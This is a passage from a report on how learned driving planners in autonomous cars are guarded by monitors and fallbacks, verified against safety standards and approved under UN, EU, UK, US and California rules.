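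where u is the command that the car carries out. A command is admissible if the predicted results stay safe and the car can still complete its trip. The fallback in that system keeps to the lane and slows down.

Engineers can verify the monitor and the fallback without analysing the planner, as in the highway proof. The resulting guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The monitor has correct positions and speeds, or knows how large the errors can be.
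- It intervenes while the fallback still has enough room.
- The fallback is safe from every state in which it may take over.
- Other road users stay within the limits that the proof assumes.
- No single fault disables the planner, the monitor and the fallback together.

*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies noisy perception, delays and uncertain human behaviour as the main difficulties in applying such guarantees to a real car. Even a half-second delay can cause a collision. A car at 30 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 75 metres to stop. If the monitor intervenes 75 metres from an obstacle, and sensing, computing and applying the brakes take half a second, the car travels 15 metres before it slows and hits the obstacle at about 48 km/h. To prevent this, the monitor has to intervene at 90 metres, when the planner might still have solved the problem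 itself. Intervening earlier is safer but overrides more plans that would have worked.

The guarantee is weakest when no safe manoeuvre is available. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), the car starts a recovery manoeuvre only if that manoeuvre passes a full safety check. If none passes, the car brakes, even though the braking has not passed the check. The car is more likely to lack a checked option in an unusual situation than in an ordinary one.

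Someone who knows the fallback can predict what the car will do after the monitor intervenes, but they would have to predict how the planner, the perception system and the monitor will behave to know when the monitor will intervene.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

A car that cannot continue safely should perform a minimal risk manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stopped or otherwise stable state. Waymo (2017) described its fallback in a safety report as a transition to a "safe stop". On a quiet city street, stopping is usually safe because other traffic is slow and the car is visible.

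A car that stops in a freeway lane may be hit from behind. A driver at 30 m/s who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 metres to stop. If a truck blocks that driver's view and then changes lane 60 metres before the stopped car, the driver hits the stopped car at about 97 km/h. Pulling onto the shoulder reduces this risk, but the car has to cross traffic to get there, perhaps with the same faulty perception that triggered the alarm. In simulation, Shu and colleagues found that replayed traffic sometimes ran into cars that their safeguard was holding still, and that letting those cars creep forward halved the number of scenes with these collisions.

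Stopping on a rail crossing can be worse than almost any alternative. A train cannot steer, and a heavy one may need more than a kilometre to stop. A five-metre car moving at 10 m/s clears ten metres of crossing in 1.5 seconds, so it should usually keep going even if the monitor raises an alarm halfway across. The better safeguard is to keep the car from entering until there is room on the far side.

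Moving after a stop can also be a mistake, as when a Cruise taxi in 2023 stopped and then dragged a pedestrian while pulling over to clear the road. The right fallback therefore depends on where the car is and what has just happened, so choosing it requires some of the same capabilities that may have just failed in the car's planner.

The low accuracy of alarms makes the choice harder. Let p be the chance that an alarm is correct, h the chance of a serious crash if the danger is real and the car continues, and s the chance of a serious crash caused by stopping. If stopping removes the original danger, it is the better choice only when

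p · h > s.

With p = 0.001 from the earlier example and h = 0.5, stopping is worthwhile only if fewer than one in 2,000 stops causes a serious crash. A stop on an empty side street is probably that safe, but one in a freeway lane after a blind bend may not be. The car should therefore respond to a weak alarm with something mild, such as easing off slightly or leaving a larger gap, and stop in a live lane only on strong evidence.

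### One large network or a separate guard?

Companies disagree about how much of this should sit outside the main network. In its August 2026 post, Waymo calls an independent validation layer "non-negotiable" for expanding driverless service safely. The layer checks every proposed trajectory against "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws" and acts as a "hard backstop" if one breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo argues that a network that maps pixels directly to steering can fail in ways nobody can trace. Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that a single large model makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate to go to full autonomy safely and at scale".

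The same post describes the validation layer as "AI-based", with techniques that include reinforcement learning, so the layer itself has to be verified. If a trained network only helps to find risky paths and a fixed formula is used to accept or reject them, engineers can analyse the formula. If the network's output determines whether a path is acceptable, they have to show that the output is correct in scenes nobody has tested, which was the original problem with the planner. Judging one path is a narrower task than driving, so it may be easier to test, but Waymo has not explained which decisions its layer leaves to a trained network.

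It is also unclear how independent the layer is. Waymo wrote in December 2025 that the decoder that generates the car's trajectories also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies on those signals, an error in the shared model could affect both the path and the check on it, as the wrong road edge did in Shu and colleagues' tests. The layer can enforce a traffic law only if the system recognises that the law applies, and the layer did not keep Waymo's cars out of closed freeway lanes.

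Tesla and Wayve argue for one large network. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has acknowledged that the company's earlier modular software was easier to debug, but said "codifying human values was really difficult". Wayve argues that a single network adapts more easily to new cities and conditions. Understanding AI links both companies' confidence to the "bitter lesson", the observation that simple designs trained at larger scale often end up beating those with more hand-built structure.

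In unusual situations, a separate guard can also reject a response that is odd but right. A guard that enforced only the RSS following distance would have made the car brake into the toolbox instead of swerving round it. The more rules a guard enforces, the more the car's behaviour in a new situation depends on what the rule-writers foresaw. This is a good reason to keep the rules few and rank them, but only a weak argument for removing the guard, because nothing would then stop the network from carrying out a wrong manoeuvre.

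The companies' designs differ less than their slogans do. Understanding AI points out that Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but it could find no details about it. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo has said there is "no consensus yet" on whether a driving model should be one component. Commercial interests also influence the debate. Axios notes that the safety standards Waymo wants others to adopt favour Waymo, which has a long head start. Wayve is selling its system to carmakers, and has raised $2.8 billion according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026).

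In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA runs a learned, end-to-end driving system alongside a "parallel classical safety stack", according to Kani in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*. According to NVIDIA's product page, the safety-certified stack covers perception as well as planning. A separate perception system could catch the kind of error that Shu and colleagues' safeguards missed, unless both systems depend on the same blinded camera. Neither description covers what the car does when the two stacks disagree. If one stack's plan is to brake and the other's is to swerve, choosing the wrong plan may cause a crash, and so may a compromise between them.

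Lambert (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*, reports that Mercedes will also use Wayve's system in future models within two years, so the company has not committed to one side.

### Public evidence on the dispute

Waymo's low crash rate shows that a system with a validation layer can drive well on average. It does not show how much the layer contributes, because Waymo's cars also differ from Tesla's in their sensors, maps, remote support and operating areas. The CLA was the best performer of 2025 in Euro NCAP, a European car-safety programme, but the programme rates crash protection and driver assistance such as emergency braking, and Kani's account of the award does not separate the classical stack's contribution from that of the rest of the car.

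Experiments can separate the effect of perception from that of a safeguard, but only with research planners. In the highway study, the monitor prevented every crash, but it had perfect information about both cars. Shu and colleagues' safeguards, which had to rely on the planner's camera-based map, reduced incidents by about one-eighth on the larger set of scenes. Accurate perception that is separate from the planner's therefore seems to matter at least as much as having a safeguard.

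Some evidence also supports keeping a conventional, rule-based planner as the fallback. *Beyond the Benchmark* compares the rule-based PDM-Closed with the learned Diffusion Planner on simulated drives of 16 seconds. When given the true positions of the objects in view, the rule-based planner completed 89.7% of the drives without causing a collision, breaking a rule, stalling or leaving the road, and the learned planner completed 56.8%. However, the simulation only replayed the other traffic, and no company uses either planner in driverless cars.

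A more direct test would run a production planner through the same simulated scenes with and without its guard. A company could also record how often the guard overrides the planner on the road. People could then check a sample of the overrides for false alarms and a sample of the paths the guard accepted for misses. None of the companies' descriptions of their systems includes either figure.

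## What must be shown before such a car is allowed on the road?

A company that wants to release a learned planner has to turn its proofs, simulations and monitor tests into an argument that somebody accepts. In the European Union, an official body has to accept the argument before the car goes on sale. Under United States federal law, the company decides for itself whether the argument is good enough, and officials can step in afterwards. Technical standards let governments choose who must accept the argument, but they set out what it should cover, including situations nobody foresaw.

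### What the standards require

The standard ISO 21448 (2022) covers dangers that arise even when nothing in the car has broken. For example, a planner with no software bugs can still steer the car between the cones of a closed lane. The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the car's behaviour in them is hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
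| **Known** | The car ahead brakes, and the tested car stops in time. | The car enters a coned-off lane in simulation, and engineers have not yet fixed it. |
| **Unknown** | Nobody has thought of a carnival float, but the car would wait behind it. | Nobody has thought of a toolbox in the lane, and the car would hit it. |

The developer has to set and justify a target for the remaining risk, then shrink both hazardous groups until the risk meets it. For known hazards, engineers change the design and test the change. They have to search for unknown hazards by driving, running random simulations and analysing how the system could fail. The standard sets no mileage after which they may stop searching.

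A scenario can also move from the top left cell to a hazardous one, as encounters with stopped school buses did after Waymo's August 2025 software release.

UL 4600, a 2020 standard whose drafting Philip Koopman led, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It lists topics that the developer must address or justify leaving out, but lets the developer set the pass criteria. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show a claim in the safety case to be false. For example, if a developer claims that its cars fail to stop for at most one school bus in 10,000, it has to count both the buses and the failures, and too many failures can reveal a problem that nobody listed.

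Crash-based indicators give late warning, so regulators are also interested in measuring risky driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the European Commission presented a test of such measurements in October 2026, using data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a car alone in a closed freeway lane has no vehicle close ahead, so this indicator would have missed Waymo's closed-lane failures.

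ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI components in road vehicles and extends the safety argument to their training data. The developer has to specify what the data must contain, look for parts of the operational design domain that the data does not cover, and argue that the trained model's remaining errors are tolerable in the vehicle as a whole. This lets engineers check for missing combinations of weather, road type and road user, but they cannot find a gap in a variable that nobody thought to list, such as whether a pedestrian is carrying a mirrored ball.

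### A safety case for one claim

Suppose a developer claims that the car responds safely to situations that were not in its training data. To make the claim testable, the developer might specify that such situations cause at most 0.02 serious crashes per million miles, about a tenth of the human benchmark for serious crashes of all kinds. A short safety case could then have five steps.

| Step | Evidence | Weak point |
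|---|---|---|
| Engineers know roughly how often the car meets new situations. | Fleet records and a Good–Turing estimate | The answer depends on how they define a type, and a new city invalidates it. |
| The planner handles most of them safely. | Closed-loop simulation, attacks aimed at the planner, real scenes kept out of training | A person or a model had to think of each invented scene. |
| A monitor rejects most dangerous plans. | A proof about the monitor, and tests with deliberately bad plans | The planner and the monitor may share a wrong picture of the road. |
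| The fallback is safe when it takes over. | Proof and track tests | There may be no safe place to stop. |
| The company notices failures and corrects them before many recur. | Fleet monitoring, complaints and police reports | This evidence arrives only after release. |

The first four steps supply the numbers for a simple estimate,

r = f · p · m,

where r is the rate of serious crashes in new situations, f is how often such situations occur, p is the chance that the planner responds with a dangerous plan, and m is the chance that a dangerous plan leads to a serious crash despite the monitor and the fallback. The fleet in the earlier Good–Turing example met a new type of situation about three times per million miles. If tests put p at 2% and m at 5%, r is 0.003 per million miles, and the claim holds comfortably.

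The weakest step in the argument is from the new situations that engineers tested to those they did not. If p is really 20% in the untested situations and m is 60%, r is 0.36, which is higher than the human rate for all situations together. The tests cannot rule this out, because they included only scenes that somebody or something had already produced.

A driving record can rule out a rate of 0.36 serious crashes per million miles in new situations. At that rate, a fleet would have about 72 such crashes over 200 million miles, and the company would certainly know. No such record exists before the first release, so the developer has to limit the harm a mistake could do. If the first cars drive only 100,000 miles before a review, the expected number of these crashes is 0.036 even at that rate. A gradual release therefore supports the safety claim better than another thousand simulated scenes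 of a familiar kind, although it exposes the public to some of the risk it is meant to measure.

### The United Nations regulation

A United Nations forum on vehicle rules voted for two regulations on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, and each country decides how much of it to write into national law.

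Regulation 185 is not yet in force. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it will be considered adopted, and will take effect, unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months. The earliest it can take effect is therefore the end of January 2027. UN News had expected the rules to take effect about a month after the June vote, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027, which fits the notice.

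Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, sets out the main duties. The manufacturer must

- run a safety management system from development to the end of the vehicle's life, with internal and external audits,
- test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that the simulation is credible,
- describe the operational design domain and present a safety case, and
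- monitor the cars in use, report safety problems and record driving data.

Authorities assess the evidence and can demand demonstrations or further tests. The driving requirements are qualitative, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The text sets no crash rate or number of miles. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the two regulations rely more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

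Neither regulation has special requirements for learned planners. In University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Professor Siddartha Khastgir praises the regulation's technology-neutral approach. Japan is less sure that neutrality is enough, and in October 2026 it raised three difficulties with end-to-end models: outsiders can see little of how they decide, tests are hard to reproduce, and investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident. It proposed that the experts agree on the issues before considering amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group that will take this up holds its first meeting on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to submit drafts. Its mandate requires any new rule to be technology-neutral, so a rule for end-to-end models alone will be difficult to write.

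The European Union already approves driverless vehicle types before sale. Since 2022 it has allowed up to 1,500 registrations of each type a year under a small-series scheme. The European Commission concluded in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) that it could begin lifting that limit with automated valet parking, and added specific tests for it. For example, testers place an object in the car's path behind a curve, on a ramp and in a parking space, and the car must stop before reaching it. A fixed list of tests is workable because the car stays in a parking area and drives at no more than 30 km/h.

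Detailed rules can also exclude a learned system, however safe it is. According to slides on CIRCABC, the European Commission's document-sharing site, driver-assistance systems with end-to-end models may not meet all the current requirements, partly because engineers cannot always hold such a network to specific limits and tests are hard to repeat. The slides describe an exemption procedure for new technologies. Driver assistance leaves a person responsible for the car, but fixed limits would pose the same problem for a trained network in a driverless car.

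### Britain, the United States and California

Great Britain has passed a law requiring authorisation but has not finished the system for granting it. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car passes the "self-driving test" if its maker designed or adapted it to drive itself and it can do so "safely and legally", according to the government's consultation document, *Automated Vehicles*. Ministers must also publish a statement of safety principles to guide authorisation decisions. The draft, in *Automated vehicles* (2026), appeared on 17 June, and the consultation closed on 9 September. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* lists ten draft principles, which aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The government expects to complete the framework by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister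 for Roads and Buses* (2026). Officials will also use the principles to evaluate how authorised fleets perform each year.

The draft treats predictability as a separate requirement. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from a transport industry body that supports the draft, lists behaving predictably around other road users among its topics. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) also mentions explainability. A learned planner that avoids every collision could therefore still fail the predictability requirement, for instance by giving way on a main road when other drivers expect it to continue. It is not yet clear how an official would measure predictability, because the government has yet to consult on the authorisation process.

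United States federal law has no approval step for driving software. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which by law must be specific and objective. Such standards suit braking distances much better than judgements about when to cross a solid line. NHTSA acts mainly after release, through investigations and recalls. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect has five working days to report it. NHTSA's standing order on crashes, as amended in 2025, also requires companies to report the most serious crashes involving automated driving within five days of learning of them. These duties are the same whether the planner is trained or hand-written.

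NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and is accepting public comments until July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases, work zones and encounters with emergency responders among the possible chapters. Waymo's recent failures involved work zones and encounters with emergency responders. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's powers over automated vehicles and replace state rules with a federal framework.

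California requires companies to get permits before releasing self-driving cars. The California DMV announced revised rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company with ordinary-sized cars tests first with a safety driver and then without one. It must cover 50,000 miles at each stage before moving on, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The company must also submit a comprehensive description of its safety case, which the department reviews, possibly with outside experts. Robotaxi companies must also satisfy the state's utilities commission, whose rules are unchanged, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026).

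Driving 50,000 miles can expose a poor system but provides almost no evidence about how it handles rare situations. Waymo's fleet covers that distance in about two hours. The chance of meeting an event that occurs once in 10 million miles is 0.5%, and by the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a serious crash is consistent with a crash rate nearly 300 times the human one. The permit therefore relies on the safety case to cover situations nobody foresaw. After release, the department can limit a fleet's size, location, speed and weather conditions. It banned Waymo from freeways after failures that the permit process had not prevented.

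| Rules | Position in December 2026 | Official approval before release? | Treatment of learned planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Not in force before late January 2027 | Yes | No special requirements, but end-to-end models are on the agenda |
| Great Britain | Act passed, framework due by late 2027 | Yes | Draft principles on predictability and explainability cover any design |
| United States, federal | Self-certification, reporting and recalls | No | No special requirements |
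| California | Revised rules adopted in April 2026 | Yes, by permit | Same mileage thresholds for trained and hand-written planners |

China has chosen a mandatory national standard for automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028.

### Waymo's own release test

None of these rules defines "safe enough" numerically, so developers have to write their own definitions. In June 2025 Waymo published twelve acceptance criteria for releasing its software. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the criteria help to establish that the system meets its stated requirements, performs well for its intended use and location, keeps known risks under control and has monitoring that can catch new ones. They combine measurements with qualitative judgement because Waymo believes that no single metric can establish safety. The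 company tries to predict the risk before release, then checks the prediction against real-world crash data.

Two internal bodies, the Safety Framework Steering Committee and the Safety Board, help keep the remaining risk within targets that Waymo has set beforehand. The post describes the questions Waymo considers before a release but does not give the targets, so an outsider cannot tell which answers would lead Waymo to stop a release.

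Waymo applies the same analysis to new cities, new vehicles and safety-relevant software updates. It released the software with the school-bus fault on 20 August 2025, about two months after publishing the criteria. Either the review missed the fault because the tests had a gap, or Waymo misjudged which updates affect safety and did not fully review the release. School buses were a known situation with a clear rule, so a test for them was much easier to write than one for a situation nobody had seen.

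### Checking a retrained network

Retraining changes numbers throughout a network, so it can alter behaviour in scenes that the old version handled well. A better overall failure rate can hide this. Suppose the old network fails in 100 of 10,000 test scenes and the new one in 80. If the failures are unrelated, about 79 of the 80 will be in scenes that the old network passed. Hard scenes tend to be hard for both versions, but even if the old network also failed in half of those 80 scenes, the other 40 are new failures. Engineers therefore have to rerun every scene the old network passed as well as those they meant to fix.

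After retraining the network, engineers have to redo any proofs about its weights, repeat the search for attacks, and recalibrate any monitor that uses the planner's own features to measure how unfamiliar a situation is. Proofs about a monitor that is separate from the network remain valid.

The old network's miles on the road are the hardest evidence to carry over. If λ_old is its rate of serious crashes and δ is the rate at which the new network has such crashes in situations the old one handled safely, then

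λ_new ≤ λ_old + δ.

To show with 95% confidence that δ is below 0.01 per million miles, about 5% of the human rate, engineers need 300 million miles without such a crash. Waymo would take 17 months to drive that far, which is too long to wait for each regular release. Only simulation can supply the miles in time, and it has to be accurate enough to reproduce the new failures.

The rules deal with updates mostly through the manufacturer's procedures. In discussions recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, a French expert supported validating software and then freezing it, and an expert from the International Telecommunication Union advised considering a ban on systems that continue learning in use. Freezing ensures that the car drives with the approved network, but it does not address how to handle the next version. UN rules require the manufacturer to have a system for managing software updates, which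 must include checking whether an update affects anything an authority has approved. The Dutch vehicle authority certifies these management systems for at most three years at a time, according to RDW's *Software updates*.

Regulators have not settled how large a change to an automated driving system must be before it needs a new approval. GlobalAutoRegs lists "system updates and thresholds" among the items for the next phase of UN work. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that authorities audit how a company manages its AI, from data collection to change control, so that they would not have to re-approve each updated model. If every release had to wait months for approval, a company would have to keep operating cars with known faults or withdraw them until the fix was approved. But an audit of procedures cannot establish that a particular network still stops for school buses. An authority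 could approve the procedures and also require, with each release, the results of a fixed set of regression tests, including some it keeps secret.

In the United States, a company needs no federal approval for a retrained planner.

### Who judges the evidence?

The main criticism of all these arrangements is that developers largely judge their own evidence. Under the UN regulations, the manufacturer writes the safety case, runs most of the tests and describes the conditions in which the car may drive. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs also leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do. Even under the EU's detailed parking rules, the manufacturer specifies the smallest object the car must detect, although the authority sets the pass criteria.

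A company under commercial pressure may withhold bad news, as Cruise did from federal investigators. Even an honest company can overlook a hazard. A team that never thought of a patrol car weaving across a freeway will not test for one, and its safety case can look complete to an auditor because it answers every question the team did think of.

Developers reply that they have the data, the simulators and the people who understand the system. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says the company publishes its criteria to help officials and the public understand what "safe enough" means. Developers can also argue that a fixed public test would soon become part of the training data, and that a network could then pass it without driving better elsewhere. Regulators can point to their powers to audit, demand more tests and act on reports from the road. The motoring federation FIA is more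 cautious. In its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), advocacy director Stefano Ammirati calls the UN rules the start of an evolving framework, not the definitive validation of the technology.

The developers are right about expertise and fixed tests, but these are reasons to use outside testers with good access and secret scenes rather than leave the judgement to the company. Outside testers are especially useful for unforeseen situations because they will think of situations the company did not. They can test a car without access to its software, for example with Liu and colleagues' two-part examination. Regulation 185 allows an authority to ask for such tests, but it is uncertain how thoroughly each authority will test. The United Kingdom pointed out in September 2026 that the regulation has no specific provisions for assessing some of its requirements.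 Two authorities could approve similar cars after very different amounts of independent testing, and other countries applying the regulation would generally have to recognise both approvals.
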